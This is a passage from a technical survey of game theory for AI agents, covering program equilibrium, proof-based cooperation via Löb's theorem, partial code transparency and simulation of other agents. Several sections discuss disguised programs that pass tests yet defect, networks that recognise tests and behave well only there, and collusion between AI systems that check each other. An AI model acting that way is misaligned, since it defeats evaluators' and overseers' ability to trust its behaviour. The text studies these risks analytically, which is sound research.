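Researchers often don't know what an AI agent values, so mistakes about payoffs can be serious. But the ceiling on the probability that both agents join holds as long as one of them has the assumed payoffs and correctly judges how often the other joins in each kind of case. If Ann is that agent and her cost is known to be 2, the probability that both join is at most 0.3, whatever Bob wants. This is a reason to pair an agent whose goals are uncertain with one that developers understand well.

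A wrong prior can also raise the ceiling. If both agents think good conditions are 40 percent likely when the true figure is 20 percent, the light could turn green in one-third of bad cases and they would still join, so the ceiling rises to 0.2 + 0.8/3. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that their approach allows for a wide range of information but only one shared prior. Their 2017 paper, *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, develops an alternative that doesn't assume a prior. It keeps any action that could be a best response to some belief about the possibilities the agent has not ruled out. Without further information, this allows Ann and Bob to join every time, because each might be sure that conditions are good and that the other will join. If both observe conditions, the ceiling is 0.2 again, because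 joining in bad conditions is never a best response.

Small departures from obedience do less harm. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) bounds the predictions of a model that is only approximately true, and tests the method on auctions, matching and collective choice. Some predictions were much more robust than others. Calculating the bounds exactly is computationally hard even for two players, so the paper approximates them.

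The ceiling also changes little if agents have to pay for their information. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) shows that such agents won't pay to distinguish two situations if the same action is a best response in both. This rules out the exact light described above. At green, the agents are indifferent between joining and staying out, so they could avoid paying by always staying out. If the light turned green slightly less often in bad conditions, joining on green would be strictly better, and the information could be worth a small price. The agents can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.3 without reaching it. Denti and Ravid prove that, for almost all payoffs, nearly every outcome that is possible with free information is also possible when agents have to pay for it.

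Timing matters more, because an agent that can see what the other has chosen and change its mind will withdraw if it finds itself joining alone. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2022) defines a stricter equilibrium for such cases, in which no agent regrets its action after seeing the others'. In the joint project, this lowers the maximum probability that at least one agent joins from 0.4 to 0.3. For agents that act over several stages, *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) proves a version of the equivalence theorem in which the mediator makes new recommendations at each stage.

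Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) also apply the method to software agents in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*. They start from the way many learning algorithms work instead of assuming that agents form correct beliefs. An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action. If average regret falls to zero, the agents' average behaviour approaches a looser version of Bayes correlated equilibrium, which only requires that each agent does at least as well by following its recommendations as by ignoring them all and repeating one action. The paper's 2026 version uses this result to estimate sellers' costs from prices in an online marketplace for used smartphones, and finds lower markups than on centralised platforms.

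In the joint project, the looser condition gives the same upper limit. Always staying out earns 0, so an algorithm without regret must earn at least 0 on average. This alone implies that b is at most g/2. A language-model agent may not be designed to minimise regret, but a developer that knows its payoffs can check its record. If either agent has earned at least 0 on average, and conditions were good in 20 percent of rounds, then both agents joined in at most 30 percent of all rounds.

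## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's source code?

Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a computer program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the basic example to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The theory starts from the most favourable case, in which each program sees the other's complete code and that code is certain to run.

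### Exact copies

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the other program's text with its own, cooperating if they match and defecting otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 2. If Ann submits a program with any other text, Bob's program defects, so she gets at most 0. Neither owner gains by switching. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating when Bob's action is fixed, but here Bob's action depends on which program Ann submits.

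Tennenholtz generalised this in a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes equilibria can support. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it for any number of players. A combination of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by acting independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because Bob can defect and Ann's best reply then earns her 0.

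Mutual cooperation meets these conditions, but so do mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs each check the other's source code for an expected text. If both find it, Bob's program always cooperates and Ann's cooperates half the time. A program that doesn't find it defects. Ann averages 2.5 and Bob 0.5. Bob would prefer the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation, but if he changes his program, Ann's defects and he gets at most 0.

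Matching texts would also make cooperation possible in the joint project with endless confirmations and c = 2. The plan in which Ann joins whenever conditions are good and Bob joins if he has received a message failed there only because it wasn't binding. Suppose that, before Ann observes conditions, each submits a program that follows the plan if the other program has the expected text and stays out otherwise. Ann earns 0.194 on average and Bob 0.198, and either would get at most 0 by submitting a different program. Lost messages no longer matter, because neither program can depart from the plan once the messages stop.

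Cooperation that depends on identical source code is very brittle. Adding one comment to a copy of a program makes the two versions defect against each other, and so does writing one version in C++ and the other in Python. Developers who have never met are unlikely to write identical code, so researchers have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does.

### Searching for a proof

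One such program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can earn more than 2 against it.

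Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen in this case. Around 95 percent guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

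The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both searches succeed.

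The theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." If it does have a proof, the programs could verify that proof and combine it with the sentence to prove that they both cooperate. Finding this second proof would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is exactly what the sentence says. This argument therefore proves the sentence, and because the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate.

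Bárász and colleagues used this method in 2014 for idealised programs with unlimited time and memory. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved a version for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. The two programs can have different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

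Searching alphabetically through every possible proof would take far too long, but a developer can have the program try known proofs first. A harder problem is that the other program may be a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If two programs always ran each other, neither would finish, since each run would start another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's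 last move.

When two of these programs play each other, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without checking, and every run above it copies that choice. Both programs therefore always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, each chain is 20 runs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, or 3ε on average. Cooperating earns 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 2/3.

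With three players, each program has two others to run. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, so if ε is below 1/2 the runs can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to use. Each simulated program receives the sequence with the beginning removed, so it uses fewer levels than the program that started it, and the process must end. With shared random numbers, these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues proved that without them, no program that works by simulation can support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

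Developers who choose different methods may still be able to cooperate. Oesterheld proved that his simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other, though neither cooperates with the program that accepts only exact copies. Cooperation can fail with PrudentBot, a stricter proof-based program that also requires proof that its opponent is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects. With ε = 0.05, Oesterheld's program defects against that program 95 percent of the time. If PrudentBot requires 99 percent, it defects against Oesterheld's program, even though both developers wanted cooperation.

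### Surprising match-ups

Changing DupocBot's default action produces CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots defect against each other if their maximum proof length is large enough. Finding a proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If their code were hidden, neither could find the proof and they would cooperate.

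Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for the mirror-image proof that DupocBot defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have proved something false. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, which gives DupocBot's owner 3 and CupodBot's owner −1.

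Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". With a large enough maximum proof length, this program defects against every program, but the earlier paper states that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. If the program defects, "if I cooperate" is false, so the whole statement is true whatever the other program does. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

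The 2026 paper covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs and leaves nine undecided. Settling those nine depends on an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof will fail. So even an analyst with the complete code of two short programs may be unable to tell whether they will cooperate. The paper's proofs are computer-checked. AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of their 159,000 lines in about two months, so AI systems can already write proofs about simple programs.

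### Which equilibrium?

Full transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out defection. If Bob submits a program that always defects, no program can earn Ann more than 0, so two unconditional defectors are always an equilibrium. For a library of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria. The programs always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third has a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each owner averages 1.5.

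They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they tried with this library ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 percent of populations with a larger library of ten programs. This is good evidence that cooperation does well when developers can see what succeeds and adjust. It is weaker evidence of cooperation between two owners who each submit one program and never meet again.

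Those owners still need beliefs about each other. Suppose Ann is choosing between DupocBot and a program that always defects. DupocBot earns her 2 against either an unconditional cooperator or another DupocBot. Always defecting earns her 3 against the cooperator and 0 against DupocBot. If these are the only possible opponents, she should choose the program that always defects only if she thinks an unconditional cooperator is more than twice as likely as a DupocBot.

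Code-reading helps more in the joint project. When both owners know that conditions are good, Ann can submit a program that joins only if it can prove that Bob's program will join. This conditional program never joins alone, so she loses nothing by submitting it, however large c is. She also doesn't need to be 2/3 confident in Bob. It is still an equilibrium for both owners to submit programs that always stay out. But Ann has no reason to submit one of those if she sees any chance that the conditional program could prove that Bob's will join.

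*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studied strategies written in ordinary English. In each match, a language model interprets both players' strategies, and then one player either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. In a tournament of nine strategies with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, Mirror, which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, scored highest, and a strategy that never shares scored lowest. It was still an equilibrium for all players to use the selfish strategy.

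When Mirror meets itself, sharing and not sharing are both consistent with its instructions. Claude chose sharing, and so did the majority when Glass added GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as judges. The cooperative result therefore came from the judges' interpretation of the strategy.

Two other strategies in the tournament both support cooperation but punish each other. One refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, and therefore with unconditional cooperators. The other refuses to share with anyone who would exploit an unconditional cooperator. They don't cooperate because each can read the other's rule accurately.

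### Language models as programmers

In a 2013 tournament that Glass describes, people submitted programs that could read one another's code, and the top three ignored the code and played randomly. Language models are better suited to the task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Newer models are much stronger, but this was also an easy version of the problem, because the opponent did not read code or react to anything.

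Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the Kimi-K2 model write Python programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of programming per run. In each round, the programs played either ten turns of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Before rewriting its program, an agent saw its opponent's previous code and the results so far. Some agents simply had to maximise their score, some had to do so without deception, and some were allowed to deceive.

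The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents were still reacting to each other, since a GPT-4o judge classified only 9.9 percent of later programs as independent of what the opponent had done. But they adjusted their programs between rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Repeated play therefore explains much of the cooperation in this experiment, which is weak evidence that language models would cooperate in a single game by reading code.

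The researchers used the average scores to simulate competition between the types of agent. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers had the advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, tested games in which both players want the same outcome. Two o4-mini agents took turns rewriting their programs, each after reading the other's current code. They quickly reached the best outcome in three small coordination games. In one of these, both players get 11 if they choose the best pair of actions, but lose 30 if one of them switches to its action from the second-best pair. Taking turns removes most of that risk, because each agent knows what the other's program will do when it writes its own. In a more complicated food-gathering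 game, the agents' results were unstable and got worse in later rounds.

### What do the agents still have to believe?

Aumann and Brandenburger's results left open how players who choose simultaneously could know each other's strategies. One way is to read each other's source code. If Ann's program can prove that Bob's will cooperate, she doesn't need to know what Bob wants, whether he is rational or what he believes about her, so a finite proof replaces an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Critch and colleagues go further and argue that agents who understand each other well enough to play a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game could often use that understanding to make commitments and do better.

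Ann's and Bob's programs must still be able to analyze each other's code. A DupocBot defects against a perfectly cooperative program if that program's code is too complicated or the proof of its cooperation is too long. A CupodBot that can consider only proofs of up to ten characters makes the opposite mistake. It cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving even that simple fact takes more than ten characters.

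Both programs must also rely on a proof system that proves only true statements, and Critch's theorem assumes they use the same one. If Ann's developer trusts a system that Bob's doesn't, Ann's program may accept a proof that Bob's rejects, and the argument from Löb's theorem no longer guarantees cooperation.

Code also doesn't show what a program has observed. Ann's program may be able to prove that Bob's program joins whenever it receives a message, but it can't prove from the code that the message arrived. In the repaired joint project, the programs join despite this uncertainty because their owners fixed the plan in advance.

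Finally, the code that Ann's program reads must be the code that Bob runs. If Bob can replace his program after showing it, Ann's program may have a valid proof about a program that Bob never runs. Bob needs the same assurance about Ann's program.

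## What happens when source code can be only partly verified?

Suppose Ann and Bob again play the Prisoner's Dilemma through programs, but neither program can verify with certainty what the other's code does. Each player can submit a genuine program, which tests the other program and cooperates if the test accepts it, or a disguised one, which imitates a genuine program but always defects. The test wrongly rejects a genuine program with probability f and wrongly accepts a disguised one with probability q.

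With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, Ann gains 3 whenever Bob's program cooperates and loses 1 whenever hers does. If both programs are genuine, each cooperates with probability 1 − f, so she earns 3(1 − f) − (1 − f), or 2(1 − f), on average. If she submits a disguised program instead, Bob's cooperates with probability q and hers never does, so she earns 3q. Disguise therefore doesn't pay when

2(1 − f) ≥ 3q.

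With f = 0.05, the left side is 1.9, so q can be as high as about 0.63. A test can therefore support cooperation even if more than half of all disguised programs pass it.

Several tests together can make up for the weakness of each one. If q, the probability that a disguised program passes a single test, is 0.8, then with one test disguise has a higher expected payoff than being genuine. But if a program has to pass three tests whose errors are independent, a genuine program passes all three with probability 0.86 and a disguised one with probability 0.51. The expected payoff is then 1.71 for a genuine program and 1.54 for a disguised one. The errors may not be independent, however, because a disguise that gets past a test once may get past it every time.

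Wrong acceptances matter less in the joint project. When conditions are good, a program gains nothing by pretending it will join and then staying out. Wrong rejections are the main danger, because Ann's program may accept Bob's and join while Bob's rejects hers and stays out. With c = 2, joining is worthwhile only if f is at most 1/3.

### Ann's beliefs about Bob matter again

The calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that Bob has submitted a genuine program. With a perfect test, Ann could drop this assumption at no cost, because her program would never cooperate with a defector. With an imperfect test, a genuine program loses q on average against a disguised one. Let p be the probability Ann gives to Bob's program being genuine. Hers should be genuine too if 2(1 − f)p − q(1 − p) is at least 3qp, which simplifies to

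p ≥ q / (2(1 − f) − 2q).

| Chance that a disguised program passes (f = 0.05) | Confidence in Bob that Ann needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.475 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 |

The developers are now playing a coordination game. It is an equilibrium for both to submit genuine programs, and also for both to submit disguised ones. The genuine equilibrium is risk-dominant when q is below 0.475, and the disguised one when q is above it.

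### Beliefs as inputs

Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general model of partial transparency, in which a program receives incomplete information about its opponent's program. Each developer, Ann or Bob, chooses a program from a finite library. Bob's program receives a belief instead of Ann's code. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program in the library. A transparency map determines which belief Bob's program receives for each program Ann might submit, and a second map determines which belief Ann's program receives about Bob's. Each program then chooses an action based on its belief. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither developer could earn more by submitting another program from the library, given that the switch may also change the belief the opponent's program receives.

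If a map produces the same belief whatever program the opponent submits, the developers are in effect choosing actions in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If it always gives probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, the model becomes the fully transparent one. Duclaux and colleagues treat the maps as something a designer can control. For example, a company that has two AI systems check each other's work can decide whether either system may query the other or learn which model the other is.

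A program written to read its opponent's code needs a rule for acting when it has only a belief about that code. In this model, the program works out what it would do if it were certain of facing each possible opponent, then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution threshold. For example, DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose its belief assigns 0.6 to another DupocBot, 0.25 to an unconditional cooperator and 0.15 to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.85, and it cooperates at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. If it cooperates and the opponent is the defector, DupocBot loses 1, which could never happen when it could read the code.

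### Undetectable deviations

Information about an opponent helps only if it is connected to what the opponent will do. Ann has undetectable deviations if, for every program π she might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every action x, the library contains a program ρ with two properties:

- Bob's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π.
- When ρ receives the belief μ, it plays x.

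Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. (An equilibrium is pure if no player chooses at random.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

To see why, take any pure program equilibrium and suppose Ann could do better by playing x against Bob's current action. She could replace her program with a suitable ρ. Bob's program would receive the same belief as before, so its action wouldn't change. Because Bob's program is unchanged, ρ would receive the same belief about it as Ann's old program did, and would play x. Ann would earn more, which is impossible in an equilibrium, so her action must already be a best response to Bob's and, by symmetry, his to hers. Conversely, two programs that always play their parts in a pure Nash equilibrium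 are in equilibrium under any transparency map, because their actions don't depend on the beliefs they receive.

Suppose Bob's program learns which company built Ann's, how large it is and when it was released. If the company could have built a defector that matches this description, these details can't support cooperation. In the opening example, this corresponds to a test that accepts disguised programs as often as genuine ones, so q equals 1 − f and disguise is always advantageous.

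Testing a program only by its behaviour has the same weakness. If Bob's program checks only how Ann's behaves on a set of test inputs, Ann can submit a program that behaves well on all of them and defects on everything else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that such tests deter defection only if programs can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. Evaluators of AI systems have the same worry about models that recognise when someone is testing them.

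### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the same eight programs as in their experiments with full transparency. They used two families of transparency maps. In the behavioural family, a program's belief gives more weight to programs that act like its actual opponent, as measured by how many of the eight they treat differently from the opponent. In the syntactic family, it gives more weight to programs whose code takes fewer edits to turn into the opponent's.

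To compare the two, they measured the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a single signal drawn from the belief would remove. This share is 0 when the signal is useless and 1 when it identifies the opponent. They tested levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine caution thresholds. For each of the six highest thresholds, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

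| Caution threshold | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small increase in transparency can make full cooperation possible. With behavioural signals and a caution threshold of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48. In Duclaux and colleagues' population simulations, every population at 0.48 and above ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below 0.48, almost all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in a narrow range around 0.14, where populations cycled without settling and both programs cooperated about a fifth of the time.

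These results also depend on the open problem about proof lengths, which leaves two of DupocBot's games in this library undecided. Duclaux and colleagues assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proofs it needs within its length limit, so it defects in both games. If it did find them, high transparency would still lead to full cooperation, but there would no longer be a single threshold, because at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria would also appear in some ranges of low transparency, separated by gaps from the high-transparency range. A designer trying to prevent collusion then couldn't assume that less transparency is always safer.

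Cooperation fails below the thresholds even though deviations are detectable in principle. In both families, each of the eight programs produces a different belief as soon as transparency is above zero, so a program that knew which belief each opponent produces could identify its opponent exactly. The programs in the experiment only add up probabilities and compare the total with α. The thresholds therefore depend on this rule as much as on the information. More capable agents might use the same beliefs better and collude at lower transparency.

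### If the library is in doubt

Duclaux and colleagues assume that the library is common knowledge. Even at a transparency of 1, a program can only identify which of the eight programs in the library it is facing. Changing a single label in DupocBot's code, so that it defects when it finds a proof of cooperation, produces a program that always defects. This program isn't in the library, and a signal based on code similarity would probably give most of the weight to DupocBot. Syntactic signals are therefore a poor basis for trust when developers can write new programs.

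Each developer may also be unsure what the other knows about possible disguises. The opening example shows how much this can matter. Let f be 0.05 and q be 0.5, and suppose that in 1 percent of cases somebody has found a perfect disguise, which always passes. As in Morris and Ui's example, a random number determines the case. Ann and Bob each learn only that the number is one of two neighbouring numbers, except that Ann can tell when it is 0. The perfect disguise exists only if the number is 0, and each number is 0.99 times as likely as the one before.

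When the number is 0, Ann submits a disguised program, because disguise is better whatever Bob does. If Bob knows that the number is 0 or 1, he thinks 0 is slightly more likely, so he is less than 50 percent confident that Ann's program is genuine. He would submit a genuine program only if he were at least 56 percent confident, so he submits a disguised one too. If Ann knows that the number is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 is slightly more likely, and Bob's program is disguised in that case, so she also submits a disguised one. The same reasoning applies to every higher number, so nobody ever submits a genuine program, even though the test works as described 99 percent of the time.

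If q is 0.4, this chain soon stops. Bob still submits a disguised program when the number may be 0, because a perfect disguise would reduce his payoff more than an ordinary one would. But when the number is 1 or 2, Ann needs only 36 percent confidence, and she has nearly 50 percent. In one equilibrium, both programs are genuine whenever the number is 2 or more, which happens 98 percent of the time.

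Kajii and Morris's theorem on risk-dominant equilibria shows that this holds more generally. If developers share a common prior and choose only between genuine and disguised programs, cooperation survives any small doubt of this kind when q is below (1 − f)/2. With f = 0.05, that lowers the limit on q from 0.63 to 0.475. Between the two limits, cooperation is possible if both developers are confident about the test and about each other, but we can't safely predict whether they will cooperate.

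### Cooperating with similar agents

A program may need very little information if that information is the right kind. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that see only one number, a noisy measure of how differently the two programs make the current decision. A mediator might provide this number, or the agents might see that their developers used the same code.

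In the simplest example, each program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below its cutoff. The true difference between two programs is the distance between their cutoffs, and each program receives this difference plus a random error between 0 and 1. The game is Ann and Bob's Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

If both cutoffs are 1, both programs always cooperate, and in the original payoffs each developer earns 2. Suppose Ann tries to exploit Bob by lowering her cutoff by a small amount d, so that her program defects more often. This makes her program less like his, so both programs receive a larger difference. Her program now defects with probability 2d, partly because of the lower cutoff and partly because of the larger difference. Bob's program defects with probability d because of the larger difference. Ann saves 2d by cooperating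 less but loses 3d because Bob's program cooperates less, so she is worse off by d.

With the right measure of difference, this method can support all the outcomes that full transparency can. Oesterheld and colleagues also found conditions under which it avoids unequal outcomes. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other player does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat both players alike, be lowest for exact copies, and give little information when it is high. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both. That rules out splits such as 2.5 and 0.5, which full transparency allows, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

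Neural networks didn't find the cooperative equilibria without pretraining. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation pays −1 each and full defection −5. The two networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In all 26 runs from random initialization, they ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. Of these pairs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77. Similarity can therefore sustain some cooperation between networks that already tend to cooperate with similar networks, but it may not create that tendency.

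### Paying to simulate the other agent

Checking another agent usually takes resources, so the agent may act on the chance that nobody will check. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which a saver considers letting a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI cooperates, the saver and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the saver loses everything and the company gains $150,000. The saver can decline, trust the AI without checking, or pay $7,000 to simulate it and learn exactly what it will do.

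Walking away is still an equilibrium for the saver. In a better equilibrium, the AI defects 7 percent of the time and the saver simulates it five times out of six. Trusting the AI without simulating it saves $7,000 but carries a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, so the saver is indifferent between trusting and simulating. The company gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates and has a one-in-six chance of getting $150,000 if its AI defects, so the company is indifferent too. On average, the saver earns $16,250 and the company earns $25,000.

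Cheaper simulation makes the AI defect less often without changing how often the saver simulates. At a cost of $1,000, the saver would still simulate five times out of six, but the AI would defect only 1 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated agent, cheap enough simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

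In other games, simulation harms both sides. Suppose two partners could start a profitable business, and one would then protect its profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate that partner and learn the password, it will steal the money. The partner with the password foresees this and refuses to start the business.

An agent that chooses at random is harder to check. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a simulation reveals only the probability of each action. This holds for a language model that samples its output, unless the simulator also knows the random numbers the model will use. In the paper's trust game, cooperation earns each side $20,000, while defection costs the investor $100,000 and earns the agent's owner the same amount. If the agent cooperates five times out of six, an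 investor who has simulated it is just willing to trust it, so the owner has no reason to offer a higher rate. But at that rate the investor only breaks even before paying for the simulation, so simulating isn't worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is for the investor to walk away.

Giving the investor the option to trust the agent with less can solve this problem. Suppose the investor can choose a safer arrangement, in which cooperation earns each side $10,000 and defection costs the investor only $25,000. The agent can't tell which arrangement the investor has chosen. The agent's owner now wants to earn full trust, which requires the agent to cooperate at least 88 percent of the time. If simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which the investor sometimes simulates the agent and both sides profit, although the owner occasionally submits an agent that always defects.

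### Revealing private information

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can commit to revealing private information, such as what they have observed, only if the other agent meets certain conditions.

A simple sale shows why the condition matters. Ann can provide something worth 10 to Bob. It costs her either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and only she knows which. If Bob makes a single offer, he does best by offering 4, which earns him 6 half the time, but the deal fails whenever Ann's cost is 8. If she always revealed her cost, he would offer exactly that and she would earn nothing. If her program instead reveals the cost only to a program that will pay 0.5 above that cost, the deal always succeeds. Ann then earns 0.5, and Bob earns 3.5 on average, up from 3.

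This works only if Bob can verify the cost, since otherwise Ann would always report 8. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, agents that can disclose information conditionally can reach outcomes that leave no possible gain unused, without needing a mediator. They also showed how to implement such agreements approximately with programs that read each other's code.

Disclosure helps less in the joint project with unreliable messages. Bob's program could send Ann's program a log proving that it received her message, but the log would be one more confirmation, and Bob couldn't be sure that it had reached her.

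### Certifying a neural network

If Bob's program is a neural network too complex for proofs, someone could still certify that he is running a particular file of weights (the network's learned numbers). This would stop him from showing one network and running another, but it would not reveal what the network will do. Lin and colleagues point out that weights are an opaque description of behaviour and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. The same weights can also produce different behaviour under different instructions, so even for two exact copies, the certificate would have to cover their instructions and any other input that affects the decision.

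Testing can turn a certificate of identity into evidence about behaviour. If a network cooperates in 300 independent trials drawn from the situations it will face, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that it defects in fewer than 1 percent of them. The certificate then shows that Bob is running the network that passed. But if the network can tell trials from real interactions, it could pass any number of these trials and still defect in real interactions.

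Cooper and colleagues note that simulation has an advantage over comparing code or weights because it treats programs that act alike in the same way. Ann's program could also run Bob's network on the exact input the network is about to receive, but this requires access to that input and to any random numbers the network uses to choose. Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies a network's internal computations, will identify features that other agents can use to predict the network's behaviour. Such a feature would support cooperation only if developers couldn't easily build a defector that has it too.

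Another option is to certify something simpler than the network, such as a readable program that it has written. Lin and colleagues' agents write programs of this kind. If such a program alone controls the action, Ann's program can analyse it without understanding the network. Bob then has to prove that the network can't override the program it wrote.

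## Does a commitment still work if others may not observe or believe it?

A commitment removes some of Ann's options, which helps her only if Bob believes she has bound herself and acts differently as a result. She can give him that belief by letting his program read or test hers or, more simply, by moving first and letting him see what she has done. Even moving first can fail if Bob might misread her move.

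### Bagwell's argument

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even the smallest chance of the second player misreading the first player's move can remove the whole advantage of moving first. In his example, Ann and Bob each choose S or C, and each pair of payoffs lists Ann's first.

| | Bob plays S | Bob plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

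Bob always wants to match Ann. If they choose at the same time, C is better for Ann whatever Bob does, so both play C and she gets 4. If she moves first and Bob sees her move without error, she can play S, knowing he will match it, and get 5.

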